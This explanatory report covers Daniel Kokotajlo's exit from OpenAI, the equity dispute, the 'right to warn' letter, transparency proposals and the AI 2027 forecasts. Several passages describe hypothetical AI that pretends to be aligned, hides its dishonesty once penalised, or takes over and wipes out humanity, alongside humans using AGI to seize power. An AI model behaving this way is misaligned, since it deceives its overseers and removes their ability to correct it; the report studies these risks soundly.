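# Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project and the push for AI companies to disclose what they know and expect

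## Why Kokotajlo left OpenAI, and the risk he sees

Daniel Kokotajlo is an AI researcher who worked from 2022 to 2024 at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Part of his job there was to forecast the future of AI. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that publishes AI forecasts. He became widely known in May 2024 for risking a large sum of money to keep his right to criticize OpenAI. Since then he has pressed AI companies to tell the public more about what they have built and what they expect.

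The case for disclosure starts from the fact that much of the best evidence about coming AI systems is held by a few frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable models), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose employees work with models the public has not seen. The companies also profit from going ahead, so outsiders have reason to distrust what they choose to publish, whether it is alarming or reassuring. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports an estimate that a leading researcher at the company gave in September 2026, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. Critics dismissed such warnings as hype meant to raise valuations and to invite regulation that would favor the dominant firms. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), which followed months of conversations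 with dozens of insiders, argues that it is reckless to dismiss people who see unreleased models. People outside the companies have very little evidence with which to settle that dispute.

People who call for "transparency" can mean quite different things. A company can report the capabilities its systems have already reached. It can publish a safety case, which is a document arguing that a particular system will not cause a catastrophe. Or it can publish its internal forecasts of when its AI will reach some capability, or of what harm may follow. A forecast of when a capability will arrive is called a timeline, and a careful one gives a probability distribution over dates rather than a single year.

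Most of the timelines in this debate concern artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Kokotajlo uses the term for AI that is at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He uses "superintelligence" for AI that is substantially better than the best humans at every cognitive task, except those with little room for improvement, such as tic-tac-toe.

### Two years at OpenAI

Before joining OpenAI, Kokotajlo was a PhD candidate in philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, according to the encyclopedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. In 2021 he had written "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast that later won him a reputation for foresight. At OpenAI he joined the policy research team. He described his work there in late 2024 in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, a podcast interview he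 gave alongside the policy analyst Dean Ball. He mostly made forecasts and wrote scenarios to help the company decide what policies to adopt before AGI arrived. He also wrote strategy documents arguing that OpenAI should test its models internally for dangerous capabilities, and that such tests could become the basis of regulation.

A third part of his job, closer to technical safety research, was trying to get colleagues to run experiments on faithful chain of thought. A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, and it is faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produces the answer. If developers could rely on that, they could read the text to find out what a model was doing.

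Kokotajlo left OpenAI on April 12, 2024. He said he had gradually lost hope that the company would become what it needed to be to handle AGI responsibly. One of his reasons was that misalignment, in which an AI system has goals or constraints other than those its developers intended, is an unsolved technical problem. He argued that if one of OpenAI's training runs produced AGI, the company would not understand the system well enough to control it, and the system might only be pretending to cooperate while it waited for a chance to act differently. He thought OpenAI was massively underinvesting in research that could distinguish such a system from one that had the intended goals.

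Kokotajlo's other reason, which he applied to the whole industry, was that competition distorts judgment. People at a company fighting to beat its rivals to market need to believe that what they are doing is good, and they will reason their way to that belief. They will have to make decisions on thin evidence, such as whether to slow down and whether a new system is safe enough to put to work on the company's own research. Kokotajlo expected people under such incentives to underestimate the risk systematically. He recalled many cafeteria conversations at OpenAI about whether current training methods might produce a model that only pretends to be aligned. Some colleagues took the worry seriously but put it off, others thought they had a plan for it, and others called it silly. It bothered him that outside scientists could neither hear these arguments nor check them.

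In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave a second reason for leaving, besides his loss of confidence. He said he had resigned partly so that he could speak more freely about the industry.

Others left too. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. Kokotajlo told the magazine that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "individually giving up". The count fits his account of the company, but it does not establish why each person left, and the reason he gave for the others was also his own reason for leaving.

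### The exit agreement

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that employees earn in installments. Equity already earned is called "vested", and people ordinarily regard it as theirs. In May 2024, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen OpenAI's exit agreement, reported that departing employees could lose all their vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars, if they refused to sign the agreement or broke its terms. It included a lifelong non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticize OpenAI, and prohibited signers from even acknowledging that the agreement existed.

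The secrecy mattered as much as the money because outsiders could mistake a former employee's silence for contentment with OpenAI, and they had no way of learning that the person might have signed away the right to criticize it. Piper also found that the company gave one person seven days to sign, although the original contract had allowed sixty.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. According to the encyclopedia article, he stood to lose about $2 million in equity. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him for The Cognitive Revolution, understood this to be most of what he owned. In reply, Kokotajlo credited his wife, who had made the decision with him and carried the same risk. Because he had not signed, he was free to describe the agreement. He had not expected much to come of it, and the size of the public reaction surprised him.

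Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized within days. In a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he "did not know this was happening". Documents later leaked to Vox showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms, as Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* recounts. Altman may not have read every clause, but a chief executive's signature makes his claim of ignorance harder to believe. The claim that OpenAI never took anyone's equity may well be true, but it is a weak defense, because the company had no need to carry out the threat if people obeyed it.

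OpenAI changed its policy. In a memo to former employees, which CNBC saw, the company wrote that it had not canceled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not the person had signed. It said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, except where those clauses bound both sides. Kokotajlo kept his equity. But the promise not to cancel equity did not protect access to share sales. OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly, so holders depended on sales that the company arranged, and Piper had reported that OpenAI at one point threatened to exclude people from those sales.

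### The "right to warn" letter

After the dispute over one company's paperwork, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies asked for a general rule on June 4, 2024. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, the adequacy of their protective measures, and the risk levels of different harms. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with the public. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold them to account. But ordinary whistleblower law did little for those employees, because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal.

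They asked companies to commit to four principles:

- to make and enforce no agreement that bars criticism over risk, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organization;
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected;
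- not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

In the last principle, the signatories conceded that employees should use an adequate anonymous channel first once one existed, but said they should stay free to go to the public until then. The four principles would protect people who might speak out, but would not require a company itself to publish a capability, a safety argument or a forecast.

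Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories may not have spoken for their colleagues. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that most OpenAI employees seemed content and that jobs there remained highly sought after. This is better evidence about morale than about risk, since one would expect employees at a fast-growing company to be content whether or not Kokotajlo is right.

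Kokotajlo went back to forecasting. By late 2024 he had recruited Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, friends with experience in AI forecasting and alignment, and expected Jonas Vollmer to join them. Their organization, first incorporated as Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc, became the AI Futures Project. Its *About Us* page lists Kokotajlo as executive director and the scenario "AI 2027" as its first major release. The work resembles what he did at OpenAI, except that anyone can read the results and he no longer has an employee's knowledge of unreleased models.

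### What the 70% means

Press coverage of the letter also included Kokotajlo's p(doom), the field's term for the probability someone gives to advanced AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. The New York Post (2024), citing The New York Times, reported that he put the chance that advanced AI will "destroy or severely harm humanity" at 70%. Severe harm includes outcomes that humanity would survive, so the figure is not a 70% chance of extinction, though people often quote it that way.

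In September 2025, Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Kokotajlo for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization. According to her summary, he expects events on their default course to end in an AI takeover and human extinction, because a superintelligent AI could pursue its goals better without people, whether or not it bore them any ill will. He gave odds of roughly 25–30% to a better future with international agreements on AI development, hardware that can verify compliance, and a democratic process for choosing the values of the most powerful systems. The remaining 70–75% includes outcomes in which humanity misses that future but still avoids catastrophe, for instance by luck, so the statement is compatible with his earlier 70% estimate of catastrophe but does not update it.

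The 70% figure is a personal judgment, not the output of a model. It expresses how worried someone is after weighing arguments that don't contain numbers. Hinton, whose own estimate is 10–20%, has said that anyone who gives such a figure is making a wild guess, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). People also define doom differently, with some meaning extinction and others including the collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of human control. Even a single person's estimate can change as others repeat it. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives his estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades.

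The same institute reports much lower figures from experts, who give a 0.3% chance that AI causes a catastrophe before the end of 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. Differing definitions probably explain some of the gap between 2% and 70%. The 2050 end date explains little of it, because Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that he gave AGI an 80–90% chance of arriving within ten years, and most of the danger he describes would follow soon after. The rest looks like real disagreement about two questions that readers can examine: how soon such systems will come, and whether the companies building them will be able to control them.

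### Ball's view of the same company

Dean Ball, who was interviewed alongside Kokotajlo in late 2024, disagreed with him about OpenAI. Ball had been a well-known critic of SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Kokotajlo supported and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. He found claims that OpenAI had stopped caring about safety hard to reconcile with what he saw. They reminded him of the commentators who, when he was growing up, were always sure that Apple was about to fail. OpenAI looked to him like a young company going through the turmoil of sudden growth, which no company manages gracefully. He thought it had to balance groups with incompatible aims and had stumbled at times. On the whole, he considered the leading AI companies "pretty responsible actors".

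Their dispute stemmed from different views of what sort of problem alignment is. Ball's intuition was that engineers can solve it well enough by patching faults as they appear. Kokotajlo answered with a comparison to SpaceX, which clears the area when it tests its Starship rocket, lets the rocket blow up if it is going to, and learns from the wreck. The company presumably takes far more care before it puts a crew on board. He was happy for developers to treat today's models like the test rockets, because if training fails to make a chatbot honest, they learn something and little harm is done. He thought this method would stop working near AGI, because by then the system would be running its developer's research and perhaps advising the military, and a failure might leave nobody able to try again.

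Ball did not claim to know that he was right. He granted that Kokotajlo had made the most compelling case he had heard against muddling through. He also granted that companies have an incentive to assume muddling through will work, since they have handled everything else that way, and said that his hunch about OpenAI's culture should not decide public policy. He thought only the companies could investigate the question rigorously, so he joined Kokotajlo in proposing four measures that would let outsiders see more of what the companies find.

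## What the 2024 and 2025 proposals ask companies to disclose

Ball and Kokotajlo set out their four measures in the TIME article *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* on October 15, 2024, a few weeks after the veto of SB 1047, a bill they still disagreed about. Both were deeply uncertain about where AI was heading. Over the next decade, they wrote, its effect might resemble that of word processing, or it might reach AGI. They pointed out that the frontier AI companies had all endorsed democratic deliberation over AI policy but rarely published their most advanced research. Voters who do not know what the companies are building might support harmful laws, or do nothing when they should act.

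Governments could impose each of the four measures by law, or companies could adopt it voluntarily. Ball and Kokotajlo thought any one of them would help on its own.

### The four measures

Under the measure on capabilities, a company would inform the public when it first observes that one of its systems has reached a major new capability. The company's own safety plan would determine when this applies, because it defines the levels of capability that call for stronger precautions. In The Cognitive Revolution, Ball gave the example of Anthropic, which at the time placed its models at level 2 on its scale and would have to say so once it was convinced that a model had reached level 3. The company would disclose that it had reached the capability but not how. It could remain anonymous if the AI Safety Institute, a federal body, made the announcement. Ball added that every company would first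 have to publish a safety plan, which most had done by then. The measure has an obvious weakness, since each company would decide what counts as major when it writes its own plan.

This duty would begin before a product is released. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, explains why that matters in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Testing before release is standard for products such as cars and toys, where the main risk is to the consumer. But a powerful AI system can be dangerous while its developer is still the only user, because someone may steal it or the developer may rely on it too much.

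Ball and Kokotajlo also wanted every company to publish its model spec, a statement of how it intends its models to behave. OpenAI and Anthropic, which calls its version a constitution, had already done so. Companies would be expected to publish the document without any triggering event, and the proposal stated no exceptions. Publication lets users tell whether odd behavior is intended and lets outsiders find mistakes in the instructions. Ball and Kokotajlo gave the most weight to a democratic reason, that people deserve to know what goals and principles guide the systems that will be working throughout their economy and government.

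In the interview, Kokotajlo gave the example of Google's Gemini, whose hidden instructions had made it add racially diverse people to pictures whether or not the user wanted them, even in pictures of Nazis. He thought the incident was funny at the current level of AI, but he found it terrifying to imagine everyone consulting an AGI whose real instructions were known only to the few people who wrote them.

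Labenz wondered whether a company might avoid this duty by having no spec and training its model to please users. Ball doubted it, because how a model behaves is central to the product. Kokotajlo mostly agreed about current models, but expected safety and commercial interest to conflict near AGI. If a method for keeping a model's reasoning readable tripled the computing power needed for the same performance, for example, the company would have to choose between a system it had good reason to trust and a much cheaper one.

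A company would also have to publish its safety cases, ideally with an explanation of how each system will pursue the intended goals. Because these documents would cover internal models, the company could redact sensitive parts. Publication would let scientists and the public look for errors, and no regulator would have to approve the documents. The article does not specify how powerful a system must be before it needs a safety case, but Kokotajlo suggested in the interview that length should grow with capability. For GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, one paragraph saying that the model was too dumb to take over the world would have been enough. A more capable system might need many pages on the experiments the company ran to check that the system was not pretending to be aligned.

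As far as Kokotajlo knew, the closest thing OpenAI had to a technical plan for aligning AGI was an unofficial appendix of two or three pages in a research paper from late 2023. Nearly everyone he asked thought the plan would probably fail. He was still glad the researchers had published it, because otherwise a small group might put a plan together at the last moment and get it past the company's leaders without outside review.

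The last measure protects whistleblowers who report extreme risks or violations of the law, using the final version of SB 1047 as a starting point. Ball considered it essential because the proposal includes no government audits, so if a company ignores its published safety plan, someone inside has to tell the authorities. Both men wanted these reports to go privately to the government, since an employee often cannot prove such a claim without revealing company secrets. The "right to warn" letter of June 2024 went further and called for employees to be free to go public when other channels failed.

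Kokotajlo particularly liked the idea of an anonymous government hotline staffed by people with technical expertise. He gave an example of a call it might receive, about a company that relies on its AI for most of its research and discovers that the AI is sometimes dishonest. Stopping would mean falling behind, so the company penalizes the dishonest answers it has found and carries on once it finds no more. The AI may now be honest, or it may have become better at hiding its dishonesty. Kokotajlo did not want a few people with large conflicts of interest to judge which was true.

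### The absence of forecasts

None of the four measures requires a company to publish its timelines or its estimate of the chance of catastrophe. TIME presents the framework as giving the public insight into the capabilities "we can expect future AI systems to possess", but a company reports a capability only after reaching it. A safety case need not include a probability. Kokotajlo said in the interview that other industries might require a quantitative estimate of risk, and that he "wasn't advocating for something that rigorous".

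Kokotajlo came closer to asking for forecasts in September 2025, when he told Rodriguez that information about "what's happening and what will soon happen" was heavily concentrated among the companies and the people they chose to tell. According to the summary of that interview, he wanted governments to require transparency about capabilities, safety risks and concerning incidents. A company could report its forecasts as safety risks, but this wording does not require it to. In December 2025, Marsh proposed a congressional committee with the power to subpoena company leaders, including for confidential information, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog. Such a committee could demand internal forecasts, although Marsh did not mention them and the public might never see the answers.

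Other people have asked for forecasts directly. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) recommends that companies state in advance which capability level and risk thresholds they predict a new model will reach. One participant in the online discussion of *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* proposed that each company keep a page stating its views on risk. In the sample text, which used invented numbers, the leadership put the risk of AI killing over a billion people at around 10%. Anthropic has voluntarily published a timeline for AGI. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of the prediction coming true at only about 6%, but credits the company for making it and says a more precise version with intermediate predictions would have been better.

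At the end of the 2024 interview, Kokotajlo said he could give substantially better answers about AGI if he knew the environment, training time and algorithm OpenAI had used for o1, its new reasoning model. He could then estimate what a hundred times more computing power would achieve. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes a similar shortage of evidence on how far AI is automating AI research. The evidence is too thin to support good forecasts, and almost all of it comes from patchy, voluntary company releases. The four measures would not provide the training details Kokotajlo wanted, because they let companies keep their methods secret. Even if every company adopted them, outsiders would know what had just been built but would still have to guess what the companies expected next.

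### The argument against training AGI in secret

Kokotajlo made larger demands in April 2025 in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an AI Futures Project essay that he had kept in draft for a year. It begins with the internal-public gap, the time between a company developing a capability and the public learning of it. He guessed that this was typically three to nine months, but gave no data. He thought there was a good chance that some company would train AGI before 2030. By default, only its leaders, security staff and a few teams would know about it for some months.

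The leaders would then have reasons to keep the secret longer, while they used the AI to automate their research and build more powerful systems. They would fear a public backlash, rivals racing harder to catch up, and enemies shutting them down. Officials hid the Manhattan Project from Congress partly because they feared losing its funding. Secrecy would also be easier than in the past, because a company whose AI does the research needs fewer people who might talk. But Kokotajlo expected the company's leaders to tell the president, because a president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might close it down, while one who already knew would regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

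As a result, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the world's most powerful AI was aligned. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which worries to act on. They might have to decide whether to redesign the system so that people could monitor its thoughts, which would take a lot of time and money and make the system weaker. They would also have to settle whom the AI should obey if the company and the government disagreed. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that it would ignite the atmosphere, and did calculations before concluding that it was safe. Kokotajlo expected the AGI project to have arguments with similar stakes, but based less on calculation and more on speculation.

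He saw two dangers in this. The first was that the group would believe its AGI was aligned when it was not, which he considered the most likely outcome. Developers can usually find and fix a fault that the system doesn't hide. But if the fault leads the system to hide it, and the system is more capable than its overseers and has access to everything, a single failure could be catastrophic. In a footnote, he gives rough probabilities for various types of misalignment, but they refer to types 0 to 6 while the essay lists types 1 to 5, and they add up to 95%, so they are best read as a sign of how worried he was.

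The other danger is that if the AGI *is* aligned, the same few people would control it. They could use it to take over the US government, or they might start with something smaller, such as asking it how to avoid trial for risks they had taken earlier. This concern does not depend on alignment being hard, which helps explain why Ball could share it. In the 2024 interview he had worried about a future in which the CIA, a trading firm and a drug company had superintelligence and ordinary people did not.

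Kokotajlo had once believed that openness was dangerous because announcing progress would intensify the race to AGI, which would be won by whoever cut corners on safety or used AGI to seize power. By 2025 he had concluded that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out even if the American public did not. The Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress. He also no longer hoped that everything would be fine if good people got to AGI first, since they too would be tempted to abuse that much power. And he now saw a middle ground between total secrecy and releasing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it.

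He was less sure of his remedies than of the diagnosis. His suggestions were that companies should:

- have their chief executives state that training AGI in secret, if it proves possible, would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it;
- post a public leaderboard of their best internal results on all the capabilities that matter, once their systems reach set benchmark scores;
- give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to every model in internal use, so that they can look for faults and do alignment research;
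- keep an up-to-date safety case in public, invite comments, and let employees criticize it online without having their posts vetted.

The 2025 proposals go well beyond the 2024 article, which Kokotajlo endorsed again. Outsiders would see actual scores, and many could test the models themselves. Kokotajlo estimated that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the safety questions. He admitted that the same small, biased group would still make the decisions, though with more voices in the conversation. He told Rodriguez in an interview that it is not a big problem yet if OpenAI has a breakthrough and waits six months to put it in a product. Once a company has fully automated its research, he said, a six-month wait is unacceptable, because nobody outside would know what had happened in the data center in the meantime.

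### Objections and replies

The comparison with the Soviet Union answers only part of the worry about racing. It has some support, since people who work on security at AI companies told Kokotajlo that the Chinese Communist Party had probably penetrated their systems already. But American companies are probably worse than governments at spying on one another. A rival could learn from a leaderboard that some result was possible, and perhaps use that to raise money to match it. Access to the models would reveal more. One reply is that investors and people in the industry mostly know what is going on, so secrecy mainly keeps the public and politicians from finding out. Fist, Khan and colleagues made a similar point in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026). They think that most or all frontier companies in the United States and China already understand the industry's general technical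 measures well, except for new breakthroughs that foreign companies lack.

*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race?* goes further and argues that openness could slow the race. If competitors could use each other's internal models, a company that built an excellent AI researcher would gain no advantage from it and would have less reason to hurry. This may be right, but it assumes that rivals get access, whereas Kokotajlo proposed access for outside researchers such as academics. His plan might therefore leak enough to help competitors without removing the advantage of being first. Kokotajlo does not try to measure in his essay how much it would speed them up. The leaderboard looks like a much smaller risk than the model access.

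Another problem, which Labenz raised on The Cognitive Revolution, is that a company that fears whistleblowers can get rid of them in advance. Ball called the measure a bet. He thought that perhaps 250 people really matter at these companies, that many of them have high integrity, and that their employers cannot do without them. Kokotajlo agreed that the protections were not a complete solution, since the people who would speak up might be fired or kept out of important decisions. All three thought the companies were already telling their own staff less. If Kokotajlo's 2025 essay is right, Ball's bet becomes less likely to succeed when it matters most, because only a few dozen people would know enough to report anything and the president might be on the company's side.

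Critics accused safety cases of being "safety washing", or using the language of safety to make weak practices look good. They told Kokotajlo that the term "safety case" should be reserved for rigorous documents that provide real assurance. He replied that public pressure would make a light requirement stricter. When people asked about a danger, the public relations team would need an answer, and the technical staff would have to spend a few days writing one. This would at least move arguments beyond informal conversations inside the company. But the people whose judgment he distrusted would write the safety case and choose the redactions, and readers would have trouble telling a sound argument from a confident one. The access he proposed in 2025 would help because outside researchers could check a company's claims against the model itself.

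Ball was more protective of intellectual property than Fist and colleagues. He did not want everything inside OpenAI to become public, since that would weaken the incentive to invest and could harm national security and American competitiveness. These concerns explain the redactions and the rule that companies disclose a capability without the method. Fist and colleagues argue that the public interest in knowing how far each company has automated its research outweighs commercial sensitivity. They would still leave that disclosure voluntary and reserve legal mandates for risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protections and model specs.

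### Self-governance or binding rules

Ball wanted the companies to largely govern themselves for the next couple of years. He thought nobody could yet write good rules for such a confusing period, and that rules often worsen the problem they are meant to fix. He also thought regulation would draw the companies closer to the state and make them instruments of American power. He expected a government inspector to make sure an AGI never said anything offensive but miss the risk that it might kill everyone. Transparency appealed to him because it improves companies' and policymakers' incentives without telling anyone what to build. He looked to private institutions such as METR for outside checks, and to the history of insurance, which merchants developed over centuries to deal with the risk of losing ships.

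Kokotajlo wanted regulation that would move decisions about frontier AI from the companies to the government and the public. He put transparency first so that the people who later wrote stronger rules would know what was happening. When Labenz asked whether someone from outside should inspect systems during training, Kokotajlo said yes without reservation. He agreed with Ball that governments had botched many things, and said he was advocating this only for lack of better options.

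Two model releases soon gave some support to his doubts about promises. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information about its safety tests, although the company had promised the Biden White House reports on all significant new public models. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which it normally describes such tests. Some people argued that Google had not technically broken its promise, because it set no deadline for the reports. A law could set one, but Ball's objection that officials may ask for the wrong things would still apply.

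## AI 2027 and the forecasts that followed

On April 3, 2025, Kokotajlo's group published its own forecast rather than wait for the companies to publish theirs. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the following few years in detail, up to the arrival of superintelligence. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and the group wanted to describe what that might look like concretely enough for readers to check the forecast later. None of the five authors worked at a frontier AI company, and the closest they had to inside knowledge was Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI, which was a year old by then.

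### How they wrote it and what happens in it

The team wrote about the period up to mid-2025 first, then the next period, and so on until the story reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over. They drew on trends in computing power and AI performance, on comments from more than 100 people, and on about 25 war games in which players acted out the development of AGI. According to the AI Futures Project, past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff. The group also offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a good rival scenario.

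The story follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In 2025 the public gets its first AI agents, which are clumsy and unreliable, while specialized agents are already changing how programmers work. By April 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, and China has stolen model weights from the company. After that point, the authors don't consider the story anywhere near a robust prediction, because governments may take extreme steps. OpenBrain's AI then speeds up the company's research, leading to superintelligence around the end of the year.

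Secrecy drives much of the plot. OpenBrain keeps its best systems for its own research, so outsiders judge AI by models that are months old. When the company's staff find signs that its newest system is misaligned, the public learns of it only because someone leaks a memo. A small committee of executives and officials then decides whether to carry on. In the "race" ending it does, and the AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending it restricts the system, brings in outside researchers and gets an AI it can trust, but a handful of people are left with enormous power. Kokotajlo described both dangers in his essay against training AGI in secret.

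The year in AI 2027's title was its authors' modal year for AGI, meaning the single most likely one. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later, because AGI cannot arrive much sooner than the most likely year but could arrive decades after it. Many readers took the title for the authors' best guess at a date, and in November 2025 the authors added a note explaining the difference.

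They had some reason to trust the method. Kokotajlo had used a similar one in his August 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like", which predicted chain-of-thought reasoning, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and $100 million training runs more than a year before ChatGPT. The essay also gave AI-driven propaganda and censorship a much larger role than they have had so far. Its successes are impressive, but they mostly concern what AI would be like and how governments would respond, which is a different kind of problem from forecasting the date of a superhuman coder.

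### The dispute over the timelines model

The team based that date mainly on METR's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The horizon had been doubling at a fairly steady rate. The team gave a lot of weight to the possibility that each doubling would take about 10% less time than the one before.

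In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of this model, aimed mainly at its accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months. On such a curve an AI can handle tasks of any length within about four years, almost regardless of how good it is today. A system that needs ten more doublings to reach the target takes about 33 months, and one that starts a billion times lower, and so needs forty, takes about 49. Titotal argued that the results of a model so insensitive to its starting point mostly reflected the assumption built into it, and that the curve fitted past data badly. The team had also circulated a graph showing a curve that its model did not produce.

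Lifland accepted some of the corrections and revised the model, but he defended the accelerating curve. He argued that an AI that can manage a one-month project needs few new skills to manage a two-month project, whereas going from one hour to two may take many. This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it does not establish how much, and the predicted date depends heavily on the amount. The team later conceded most of this point in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), writing that people strongly disagree about how far the trend will speed up, that the disagreement can lead to vastly different predictions, and that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to automating coding.

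### The record so far

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on the quantities they had predicted for 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve the team had published.

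The authors graded their own predictions, and the overall figure depends on the method of averaging. The mean is 75% if every prediction counts equally. They also could not grade every prediction. Their best guess was that no company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but companies disclose so little about training that they could not rule one out. As more data came in, they raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August.

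Meanwhile, their timelines moved in both directions. At the end of December 2025 they published the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will automate coding and how fast AI will progress afterward. The milestone they track most closely is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table gives each forecaster's median date for it.

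| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median was more than two years later than the scenario's date for a superhuman coder. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained the first move back toward that date in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They had found that time horizons were growing faster than they had thought, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

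These are medians of very wide distributions. In August Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive by October 2070. The forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

The August update added a method that starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Uplift minus one, the part that comes from AI, seems to grow exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which points to May 2028. The method has fewer disputed assumptions than the one titotal criticized, but it requires knowing how much AI is speeding up programmers inside the companies. The team relied partly on Anthropic's polls of its own staff, in which estimated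 uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months.

### What companies publish about their own expectations

One of those polls appears in Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*. In March, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with its new model, Mythos Preview, than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR had shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

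The post is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. Anthropic described three possible futures. In the first, which it thought unlikely, the trend stalls. In the second, which it thought the evidence pointed to, AI does most of the development work while people choose the research directions. The third is full recursive self-improvement, which it called plausible. It gave no probabilities or date, writing only that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The post contains a lot of useful data about what AI was already doing at the company, but its forecast is hard to prove wrong.

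OpenAI committed itself to dates for automating AI research. In October 2025 Altman called it plausible that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). In September 2026 the company announced that it had met the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The second goal still stands, according to Chen (2026). Outsiders can hold OpenAI to these dates, although the company decides for itself when it has met them. A target is also not quite a forecast, since setting one doesn't reveal how likely the company thinks success is.

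Polling staff could fill some of this gap. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, suggested gathering estimates from employees who had thought carefully about their own speed-up, rather than from an unbiased sample. The author expected to shorten his timelines substantially if uplift turned out to be much higher than he believed, and guessed that some people at Anthropic would lengthen theirs if it turned out to be much lower.

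### METR looks inside Anthropic

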